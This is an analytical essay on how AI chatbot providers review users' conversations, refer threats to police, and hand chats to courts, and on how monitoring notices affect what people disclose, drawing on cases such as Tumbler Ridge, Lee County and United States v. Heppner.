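The original classifier finds 243 more planners than the stricter one, but people have to read the chats of 891,000 more harmless users, or about 3,700 for each extra planner. Some would accept this to prevent a mass shooting, though many plans never become attacks. If the provider repeated the exercise every week, the original classifier would need about 1,900 people reading 40 hours a week, and the stricter one would need 20 people.

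OpenAI's arrangement looks more like the stricter version. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company saying that conversations about harming others go to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. A small team couldn't read 900,000 people's chats a week, so OpenAI's software must either flag far fewer people or do most of the sorting.

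The flagged users in this example aren't a random sample of the public. Some are novelists, and others are describing what a violent partner did to them. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder could easily trigger the classifier by telling a chatbot about unwanted thoughts of hurting his child, even if those thoughts horrify him. He has more to lose from a stranger reading his chat than someone who asked for a recipe does.

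Suicidal intent presents a different problem because it is much more common. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the original classifier's error rates, most flags would be correct (about 1.2 million, against 0.9 million false ones), but reading all the flagged conversations would take about 4,400 people working full time. Software can display a crisis line in the chat to everyone the classifier flags, whereas a human team of any likely size would have to choose whose conversations to read.

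### How accurate the readers are

The calculation assumed that readers wrongly confirm only 1% of harmless users, which may be optimistic. The classifier has already removed the easy cases, so the harmless chats that reach readers are ones that look dangerous, and readers must judge them from the same text that the classifier misclassified.

OpenAI requires privacy and security training for the people who can open chats, Google describes its reviewers as trained, and Anthropic limits some of its reviews to approved staff. But the companies' public pages on human review include no figures for how often reviewers are right or agree with one another. The closest evidence is the 92% agreement between annotators and software in the Character.AI study, but those annotators were judging how personal a message was, which is probably easier than judging whether its author will hurt someone.

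Even a high rate of agreement can be misleading when danger is rare. Suppose two readers each call 1% of chats dangerous. If they chose those chats at random, they would still agree 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02%), because they would both call nearly everything harmless. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

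If the two readers agreed on 99% of chats, kappa would be about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In 10,000 chats, each reader would call 100 dangerous, but only 50 chats would be on both lists. Whether a user was reported could depend on who was working that day. A second reader can prevent some of these mistakes, but adding one exposes the chat to another person.

### What human readers contribute

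The usual argument for human review is that people understand context, but language models can read the same messages. A reviewer can tell that a poisoning belongs to a novel if the user was arguing about the hero's name ten messages earlier, and those messages are available to a model too. A person also has only the messages to go on when judging whether a dark role play reflects its author's feelings. Giving reviewers more of the history would help, but it would also expose more of the user's life.

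A stronger argument for human review is that software repeats its mistakes. A tired reviewer may misjudge one fantasy game, but a faulty classifier can flag every such game on the platform, as Anthropic's did with Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. People can find this kind of error without reading much. If 10% of a classifier's flags are wrong in the same way, someone who checks 50 random flags has a more than 99% chance of coming across at least one such error, though they still have to recognise it.

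Anthropic found that fault by having Claude rate the conversations, so a person may not always need to read them. But two programs can miss the same problem, as when the privacy check in a copy of Clio passed every description that revealed someone's disease. It seems unwise to let programs check one another without a person ever looking at a sample.

Human review can also make someone answerable for a decision. If a provider closes an account or contacts the police, the user should be able to find out who decided and why. A company can retrain or dismiss a careless reviewer. But a reviewer who has half a minute per case may just agree with the software, and then the review adds very little accountability. The company has to give reviewers enough time to assess each case and track how often they disagree with the software.

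People who lose an account by mistake will want a person to review the decision. This is a good reason to have human reviewers available, but it doesn't require anyone to read the chat before the user appeals. OpenAI is testing this arrangement with some business customers. When its software flags something, staff receive only a signal about the type of activity, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant content. The approach depends on telling customers they have been flagged, which a provider may not want to do during an investigation.

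### What the users and the readers risk

The people in these chats chose to confide in a program, many of them to avoid being judged by a person. Human review exposes them to readers they didn't choose. A stranger who doesn't know the user's name usually can't do much with what they read, and one in another country is a safer reader than a manager or an ex-husband. But someone can feel humiliated without suffering any practical harm, and with hundreds of reviewers there is some chance that one will recognise a story. Users may also become less candid if they learn that people may be reading.

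Reviewers can leak what they read. Cox's investigation relied on leaked internal documents and on real prompts that 404 Media had seen, so people other than the intended reviewers had read at least some users' words. This leak served the public because it told users about a practice most of them probably hadn't noticed, but another leaker may want to blackmail someone. Removing the reviewers would eliminate one source of leaks, though chats could still be exposed in other ways, as DeepSeek's open database showed.

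The work can also hurt the reviewers. Beasley Allen reports that confidential recordings made some of the Siri graders uncomfortable, and the small team at OpenAI couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Shorter shifts, counselling and the right to skip a conversation should reduce the harm. Software could review the worst material, but someone would still have to check its work for mistakes.

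Reviewers may also be biased. They may find a threat more believable when the writer uses an unfamiliar dialect or mentions a particular religion. Replacing them with software may not solve this, because software is often trained on human ratings and can repeat the same prejudice across millions of chats. Software is easier to test for bias, however. A provider can run two versions of a message that differ only in the writer's apparent background and compare the scores. It could also test its reviewers with similar pairs, as long as they didn't know which chats were tests.

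These objections count more heavily against quality review, because a provider could instead use volunteers' chats or pay people to write new ones. For safety review, it is best to have software rule out as many chats as possible and a person read the rest before anyone takes serious action against the user, since a false accusation is worse than an unwanted reader. That argument doesn't justify reading 900,000 people's chats to catch a few hundred more planners.

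### Safeguards on the readers

| Safeguard | In quality review | In safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identity | Helps until the story itself identifies the user | Helps until the provider has to act |
| Separating roles | Keeps contractors away from account details | Lets one person judge the text before another looks up the name |
| Access records | Discourage snooping | Also show who made a disputed decision |
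| Opt-in | Works well | Fails, because dangerous users could decline |
| Sampling limits | Cap the number of chats people read | Useful only for checking the software |
| Outside audit | Tests whether the company follows its rules | Can also measure wrong decisions |

Opt-in protects privacy best in quality review because it lets people keep their chats from reviewers altogether, but it makes the sample less representative. People who agree to share may be those with little to hide, and a model trained mostly on their chats could respond badly to users dealing with despair or addiction. Asking again after a specific conversation might help, since someone who refuses in general may be willing to share one bad reply. The request would need to make clear that a person could read the whole chat.

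Limiting the share of conversations that people review protects light users more than heavy ones. If a provider reviewed 0.2% of conversations at random, someone who had one conversation would have a 0.2% chance of a person reading it. Someone who had 500 would have a 63% chance of a person reading at least one (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). The people who use a chatbot every night because they have nobody else to talk to are therefore the most exposed. A provider could reduce this exposure by also limiting how many chats it samples from any one person.

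Access records work only if reviewers can't edit them and somebody checks them. For the business data it began retaining in June 2026, Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers can't suppress or modify, and eligible organisations can get their own access logs. Providers could reasonably offer individuals something similar, such as a notice that a reviewer had opened their chat. In a safety investigation, the provider might need to delay the notice to avoid warning someone planning an attack.

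Business customers can already get privacy terms that people with personal accounts can't. For some customers of its API, OpenAI can keep content in an encrypted log and exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another arrangement, meant for severe risks, people may read what classifiers flag. OpenAI's new system for spotting misuse without showing staff the content doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse.

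Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for all this. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, published in August 2026 by the education company DeepLearning.AI, observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released an independent audit of its new design for business data. A useful audit of human review would do more than check that a log exists. The auditor could add invented conversations with known answers to the queue, then publish how many the software flagged, how many the readers judged correctly and how often two readers disagreed.

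## How a user's words reach police and courts

When a reader confirms that a flagged conversation looks dangerous, the provider has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Passing the user's identity and words to the police, emergency services or another outside party is called a referral. Police and courts can also demand a user's chats, which leaves the provider much less choice.

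### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes what the company does when a user seems to threaten other people.

1. Software flags a conversation or an account.
2. Trained staff read the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
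3. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

When OpenAI penalises a user, it usually involves nobody else, even if it bans them for violence. The user can appeal.

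The fourth step depends on what staff take "imminent" and "credible" to mean. The policy lets staff report users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. That makes sense, since few people write out a full plan, but it also means nobody outside the company can predict which conversations will qualify.

Anthropic has published two different thresholds for disclosing user data to the authorities. Its privacy policy, quoted in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), allows disclosure to police when "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Read literally, this would cover a user who planned to burn down an empty barn next year. Its policy on government requests is narrower. According to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the company normally waits for a valid legal demand, but makes an exception for emergencies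 involving imminent physical harm or death.

After a referral, the police have to find the user. The provider may have a name, an email address and the internet address the user connected from. If the name is false, investigators can ask the internet company which customer was using that internet address, but this usually takes time and a legal demand. The provider may also be in a different country from the user. In two public cases, one in Florida and one in Brazil, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information on.

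### What 200 referrals amount to

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people were using the service weekly in February, which implies roughly one referral in the quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI did say that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence.

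Neither example seems to belong to the quarter in question. In the first, as Rijo describes it, investigators accuse a farmer in Brazil of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet, so they must have detained him around 20 June. The second is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It is probably the one that TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes, in which police made the arrest in May. The examples may show that a referral can help, but they don't show how the 200 turned out.

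The cases also differ in how much evidence there was outside the chat. In the Florida case, a man had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police identified her and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because the replies could show whether he was using the chatbot to write a story or whether it had steered him toward the subject.

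OpenAI promises a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. It has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the total number of referrals. The most useful figure would be the share of referred users whom police still considered dangerous after investigating, because even careful reviewers will report some harmless people when few users are actually planning harm.

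In the meantime, OpenAI is adding measures that stop short of a referral. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These measures could interrupt a dangerous train of thought, but they could also send the user to another chatbot, where the reviewers would know nothing about the earlier conversations.

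### Why suicidal users are treated differently

In its April policy, OpenAI mentions notifying the police only about harm to others. ChatGPT directs suicidal users to crisis lines and people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. Staff may alert a teenager's parents or, for adults, a contact the user has named. Gizmodo described much the same distinction between harm to others and self-harm a month after OpenAI first explained it in 2025.

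American law doesn't require companies to treat a user's risk of suicide differently from a threat to others. The Stored Communications Act, which governs when online services may hand over users' messages, lets a provider give them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury to any person, including the user. Anthropic's emergency exception doesn't exclude suicide either.

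The best reason for treating a risk of suicide differently from a risk of murder is that a suicidal user can respond to the offer of a crisis line, at least while they are still typing, but a potential murder victim isn't in the conversation. An armed officer at the door may also frighten a person in crisis, and some of these visits end with the police shooting the person they came to help.

If OpenAI reported to police only 1% of the estimated 1.35 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week, it would refer 13,500 cases a week, nearly a thousand times its current rate.

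But suicide and violence toward others can't always be separated. Gizmodo mentions a murder-suicide in Connecticut that news coverage had linked to ChatGPT. Many mass shooters also expect to die. A reviewer who sees only despair in such a person's messages may send them a crisis line number when somebody else is in danger. The policy also offers little to an adult who has no trusted contact and ignores the crisis line. Alerting an ambulance service or a mental health team would often be better than alerting the police, but many places have no such team.

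### Tumbler Ridge and Lee County

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then six people at the local secondary school. The shooter also died. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged messages about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the account didn't meet its threshold for doing so, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and contacted the police only after the shooting.

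The decision may well have been correct under a literal reading of that threshold, because an attack eight months away isn't imminent. The threshold was designed for someone about to act, so it gave staff little reason to report someone who might act next year.

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, which it found only after police released the shooter's name. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The policy OpenAI published that month still requires an imminent risk, but no longer requires the user to spell out the plan.

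It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over concerns about mental health, and once seized guns but later returned them. An officer who knew about both the guns and the messages might have acted differently, but OpenAI knew only about the messages and the police only about the guns. Many similar accounts may also have belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and those cases don't make the news.

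In the Florida case, by contrast, Anthropic reportedly alerted law enforcement. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun and described the situation as a "last chance". The report says Anthropic's software flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers told law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary".

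| | Tumbler Ridge | Lee County |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What the provider did | Banned the account in June 2025 and didn't tell police | Reported the messages, according to the arrest report |
| What followed | Eight people killed in February 2026 | Arrest and a felony charge, filed on 30 September 2026 |
| What is hard to know | Whether police could have prevented it | Whether she intended to hurt anyone |

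This sequence of events is the investigators' account, and Anthropic had not publicly confirmed its part by early October. No court had decided by then whether the woman was guilty. She had a public defender, and her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant normally enters a plea, was due on 2 November. Hers was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, according to the headline of *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026).

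Her remark about a diary may matter in court. Prosecutors charged her under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers threats to carry out a mass shooting only if the person sends them in a way that lets someone else view them. A paper diary in a drawer wouldn't meet that condition, but a chat with Claude might, because Anthropic's staff can read it. If it does, the human review that uncovered the alleged threat would also have helped make it a crime.

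The prosecution also has to show that she was at least reckless, meaning that she knew others might take her words as threatening and went ahead anyway. The US Supreme Court set this requirement for threat convictions in Counterman v. Colorado (2023). Somebody who sincerely thought nobody would read the words has a reasonable argument that they weren't reckless, though a jury might still doubt that an adult in 2026 believed this.

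None of this makes the referral wrong, because a reviewer who reads about a named target, a new gun and a last chance can't wait to find out how a court will interpret the statute. But deciding that a person needs a visit is different from deciding that they have committed a felony, and the provider controls only the first decision.

### The therapist's duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

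Her parents sued. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

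People who want chatbot companies to report more threats often cite Tarasoff, a case in which the psychologist called the police but the victim was still killed. The court was concerned with protecting the victim, which a chatbot company can rarely do directly because it may not know who the victim is. OpenAI's Florida referral worked better because local police identified the user's ex-girlfriend and could check the threats against the messages she had received.

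The analogy is also weaker than it looks on training, because OpenAI trains its reviewers on its own policies and brings in experts for hard cases, whereas a therapist trains for years and needs a licence. Even so, clinicians aren't especially good at predicting violence. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. During that time, 53% of the patients whom clinicians had considered likely to be violent were violent, compared with 36% of similar patients who had caused no such concern. The clinicians had met these patients, so we shouldn't expect much better predictions from someone reading a transcript.

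A therapist also knows the patient. They can ask what the patient meant, hear how the answer sounds, arrange another appointment for the next day or try to get the patient into hospital. A reviewer can do none of these things. A provider does have the advantage of the user's exact words and perhaps months of earlier conversations. It could also have the chatbot ask whether the user owns a gun, but the chatbot would then be collecting evidence from somebody who thought it was trying to help.

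The largest difference is confidentiality. A therapist must keep nearly everything a patient says secret, and the duty to protect is an exception to that rule. Chatbot users have no equivalent rule. The provider sets its own policy on who reads their chats and whether it trains models on them, and it can change that policy. Applying only the exception to chatbots would expose users to the risk of being reported without the confidentiality that makes that risk tolerable in therapy.

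California later narrowed the therapist's duty. A therapist there is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and some permit therapists to give a warning but don't require it. OpenAI's current criteria don't require an identifiable victim, so they allow the company to report people whom a Californian therapist would have no duty to report.

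That may be the right choice for a mass shooting, where there is often no particular victim to name, but it is harder to defend as an application of Tarasoff. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI, and such cases could lead a court to define what a chatbot company owes to strangers its users threaten.

### When police and litigants demand the chats

Police can often read a suspect's chats without the provider's help by searching the suspect's phone, where the chat history may be open in an app. A Washington Post review, summarised by TechSpot, found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

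| Route in the United States | Who has to approve it | What it typically yields |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a phone or computer | A judge, or the owner by consenting | Any chats the device can open |
| Warrant served on the provider | A judge | The conversations themselves |
| Subpoena served on the provider | Usually no judge beforehand | Account details such as a name or internet address |
| Emergency request | The provider | Whatever the provider agrees to release |
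| Discovery in a civil lawsuit | A judge, if the parties disagree | Relevant chats, usually from the user |

The table simplifies the law. Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 for email and remote storage, and lawyers can argue about how well it fits a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content between January and June 2026, 620 for other information, and 28 in emergencies. If OpenAI keeps making referrals at its third-quarter rate, it will make more than 400 in six months, over twice the content and emergency requests combined. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts and OpenAI doesn't have to grant all of them. Still, OpenAI may now give users' words to police more often on its own initiative than at their request.

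Investigators can also start with prompts and try to find out who wrote them. Forbes reported in October 2025 that investigators had used a warrant to seek a ChatGPT user's identity from OpenAI, based on prompts that a suspect had described to an undercover agent. The prompts were harmless, but investigators were using them to try to identify the administrator of a website that hosted child abuse material.

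Civil lawsuits can expose the chats of other people, including some who have done nothing wrong. A teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to his social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies denied this, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one chat he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. One of R.K.C.'s lawyers, Mike Morgan, said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot what he wouldn't tell a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realising that "it could end up in a defense expert's report". Morgan also said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

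Anyone who sues over psychological harm makes their state of mind relevant, so the other side can ask for evidence of it. In the past, that might have been a doctor's records or some texts to friends, but for a person who confides in a chatbot every night, it could be hundreds of pages of conversations. Courts can penalise people who delete relevant conversations once a lawsuit is likely.

### Millions of chats in someone else's lawsuit

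The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI went further because it affected people who had no part in the dispute. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The order didn't cover some business accounts, such as ChatGPT Enterprise.

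OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new data under the order ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but the logs it had already saved remained. Somebody who deleted a chat in July, expecting it to be gone in 30 days, could not have known from the delete button that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep it.

Preserving the logs didn't give the publishers access to them, but in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats. The company wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the chats that matched its search.

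In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. The publishers had argued that even chats without copied articles were relevant, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

The risk to any one user was low because the sample was a small part of what OpenAI held, the company removed identifying details from it, and a court order restricted how the publishers' lawyers could use it. But the users had no lawyer representing them. OpenAI argued for their privacy, though it also had its own interest in keeping the logs from its opponents.

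### Whether a chat can be privileged

A privilege is a rule that lets someone keep certain communications out of court even if they are relevant. Conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged. In Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), the US Supreme Court extended this protection in federal courts to conversations with a licensed psychotherapist. The case concerned a police officer who had counselling after shooting a man dead. The court reasoned that therapy depends on patients being able to speak freely.

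In February 2026, a federal judge in New York considered whether attorney-client privilege could cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work through his possible defence after he learned he was under investigation. He later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home, and he argued that prosecutors shouldn't be allowed to use them.

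Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in United States v. Heppner that the defendant's chats with Claude weren't privileged. To qualify for attorney-client privilege, a communication has to be between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and for the purpose of legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer. The chats weren't confidential either, in Rakoff's view, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected what they wrote and might disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards didn't make them privileged.

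Heppner also relied on the work-product rule, which protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and suggested that the outcome might have been different if they had.

On the same day that Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled in Warner v. Gilbarco that a litigant didn't have to show the other side what she had typed into ChatGPT. She was representing herself in an employment case and had used ChatGPT to prepare her arguments. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and held that using it didn't waive the protection for her work product. Sharing something with a third party normally waives that protection only if it makes an opponent likely to see it.

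The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked him to do the work. Neither ruling would help the person who typed *I have been drinking before work*, who had no lawyer and no lawsuit to prepare for.

Rakoff's point about confidentiality could matter much more widely. Providers reserve the right to disclose chats partly to report threats. If courts treat that right as proof that chats were never confidential, a clause meant for a few hundred emergencies weakens everyone else's privacy. But a right to disclose some chats doesn't have to make all of them non-confidential. Therapists may also break confidence when a patient threatens somebody, and their other conversations with patients remain privileged.

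Altman has called for an "AI privilege". In July 2025 he said young people were using ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and argued that their conversations should have the same kind of protection as conversations with a real one. According to TechSpot, as of late August 2026 chats generally still lacked the legal confidentiality of conversations with lawyers, doctors or therapists.

Legislators could create a privilege for chatbot conversations, and federal judges can recognise new privileges, as they did for psychotherapy in Jaffee. But when Jaffee was decided, all 50 states already protected therapy in some form, and a judge considering chatbots would have no such consensus to rely on. Someone would also have to decide which chats to protect. Protecting all of them would shield evidence of fraud as well as patients' disclosures, while protecting only those that resemble therapy would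 require someone to read them first.

A privilege would also protect users less than many might expect. It would stop a court from forcing their chats into evidence, but it wouldn't by itself stop a provider's staff from reading them or reporting a threat. Users who confide in chatbots need both the privilege and a legal duty of confidentiality on the provider. OpenAI would benefit from the privilege, since it could make users' logs harder for legal opponents like The New York Times to obtain, but the duty would restrict OpenAI.

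### Laws that require a report

American providers mostly decide for themselves whether to make a referral over a threat of violence, but federal law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The law doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI sent the centre 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 300 for every violence referral at the third-quarter rate. Several reports can concern the same user or image, so the number of people reported is smaller.

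The European Union already has a broader rule. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' information must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of anything suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. A provider that stores a user's chat history is arguably such a company.

California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, instead requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as directing them to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying any users.

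After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would impose changes if OpenAI didn't make them quickly. OpenAI announced voluntary changes that month, but a company can loosen a voluntary threshold as easily as it tightened it. A legal threshold would be more stable and would apply to every provider, including those that have no reviewers.

A company that is fined for each missed threat but not for mistaken reports may report almost anyone. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting reasonable decisions not to report as well as decisions to report. They could also put an intermediary between the provider and the police. OpenAI notes that the child protection centre reviews its reports before sending them to law enforcement. A similar body for threats of violence could compare a chat with other evidence, such as a record of seized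 guns, before police visited anyone. Because it would hold very sensitive records, mostly about people who had never attacked anyone, it would need a strict rule for deleting them.

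## How knowing about monitoring changes what people say

A provider that monitors chats to help people has to decide how plainly to tell them about the monitoring. If people confide because they think nobody is watching, a clear warning may silence some of those the provider most wants to find. If the provider doesn't warn them, they keep confiding, but only because of a false belief it could have corrected.

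The dilemma rests on four claims:

- People confide more when they think nobody will see their words or act on them.
- Many people who confide in chatbots think this.
- An honest notice would change their minds, and they would then hold things back.
- A provider that gives no clear notice is misleading its users.

If any of these claims is false, the dilemma weakens or disappears. The 2014 virtual-human experiment supports the claim about being watched, but it concerned a listener who followed the conversation live. A provider's staff usually read a chat afterwards, and users may worry less about what those readers think of them than about what the staff might do.

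### When answers have consequences

*Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study by Warner and colleagues that compared US soldiers' answers on the official post-deployment health screening in 2008 with the same brigade's answers on an anonymous survey. On the anonymous survey, soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in getting care two to four times as often, so the official form was probably missing people who wanted help.

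The anonymous sample was partly self-selected. Of the 3,502 soldiers screened, 2,500 were invited to take the survey and 1,712 did, and those with symptoms may have been more willing to answer. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if every invited soldier who didn't take part had no symptoms, the anonymous rates would fall by about a third and still be 1.4 to 2.7 times the official ones, assuming the invited soldiers resembled the rest of the brigade.

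Fear may not explain the whole gap either. Among soldiers whose anonymous answers suggested depression or post-traumatic stress, 20.3% said they had been uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. That form seems to have missed at least half of such cases, so reported discomfort accounts for less than half of the missed cases. Some of the other soldiers may have hurried through the form. Another military study found more probable post-traumatic stress on an anonymous questionnaire than on an identifiable one, but no clear difference for common mental disorders.

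A doctor's explanation of the limits of confidentiality to a teenage patient is a closer parallel to a chatbot notice, because the doctor can give it before the patient says anything. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997), 562 Californian high-school students listened to a recording of a medical visit. The researchers randomly varied what the recorded doctor said about confidentiality.

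| What the doctor said | Students willing to return to this doctor |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| A promise of confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| A promise of complete confidentiality | 72% |

Students who heard either promise were also more willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health (46.5%, against 39% of those who heard no promise). Goodwill toward the doctor was ten points lower when the promise had exceptions than when it had none, but still nine points higher than when the doctor made no promise. That nine-point difference could fairly easily be chance in groups of this size (p ≈ 0.08). The students were also predicting how they would behave with a doctor they had only heard on tape.

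The effect of a notice depends on what people believed before they saw it. Students who heard nothing may have assumed that the doctor would tell their parents, in which case even a limited promise of confidentiality was good news. The same statement would be bad news to a chatbot user who wrongly assumes that nobody reads the chats. The students' response therefore doesn't show that a chatbot provider can gain candour by announcing its exceptions.

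*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled experiments on promises of confidentiality in surveys and found that stronger promises improved responses slightly when the questions were sensitive, but not in general. In most of the early experiments, many of them connected with the US census, privacy assurances made people less willing to take part. Perhaps the assurances alerted people to a danger they hadn't considered.

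### After the surveillance revelations of 2013

In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting phone records and data from internet companies. The websites people used looked the same, but millions of people learned that they might be monitored.

A study of Wikipedia traffic followed 48 English articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. Together they averaged about 2.78 million views a month before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. The drop in June 2013 itself was sharper, at 24%, excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so the revelations could account for roughly nine percentage points of the June drop.

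The evidence that the effect lasted depends on excluding that single article. Without it, monthly views rose by about 41,000 a month before the revelations and fell by 26,000 a month afterwards. With it, the trend didn't clearly change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have led more people to read articles about terrorism shortly before the revelations, so part of the drop could be interest returning to normal.

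Other evidence suggests a smaller or shorter effect. Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%. A study of Bing searches and of Tor, a browser that protects users' anonymity, found that people changed their behaviour immediately but the change faded quickly.

Reading an article about dirty bombs differs from confiding, and people who skip it lose very little. The episode still matters for a provider that would rather keep quiet about its monitoring, because such secrets get out. The public learned from leaked documents that contractors were reading ChatGPT prompts. Users who learn about monitoring from a news story may hold back as much as they would have after an honest notice, and they have less reason to believe what the provider tells them next.

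### People who know and confide anyway

Some chatbot users confide in chatbots even though they know that other people may see their words. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika, which play the part of a friend or partner. Users knew that a company ran the character, and many felt powerless over what it did with their data. They still confided, but selectively. One user talked about relationships and sex, describing these disclosures as "medium range", but kept back the deepest secrets.

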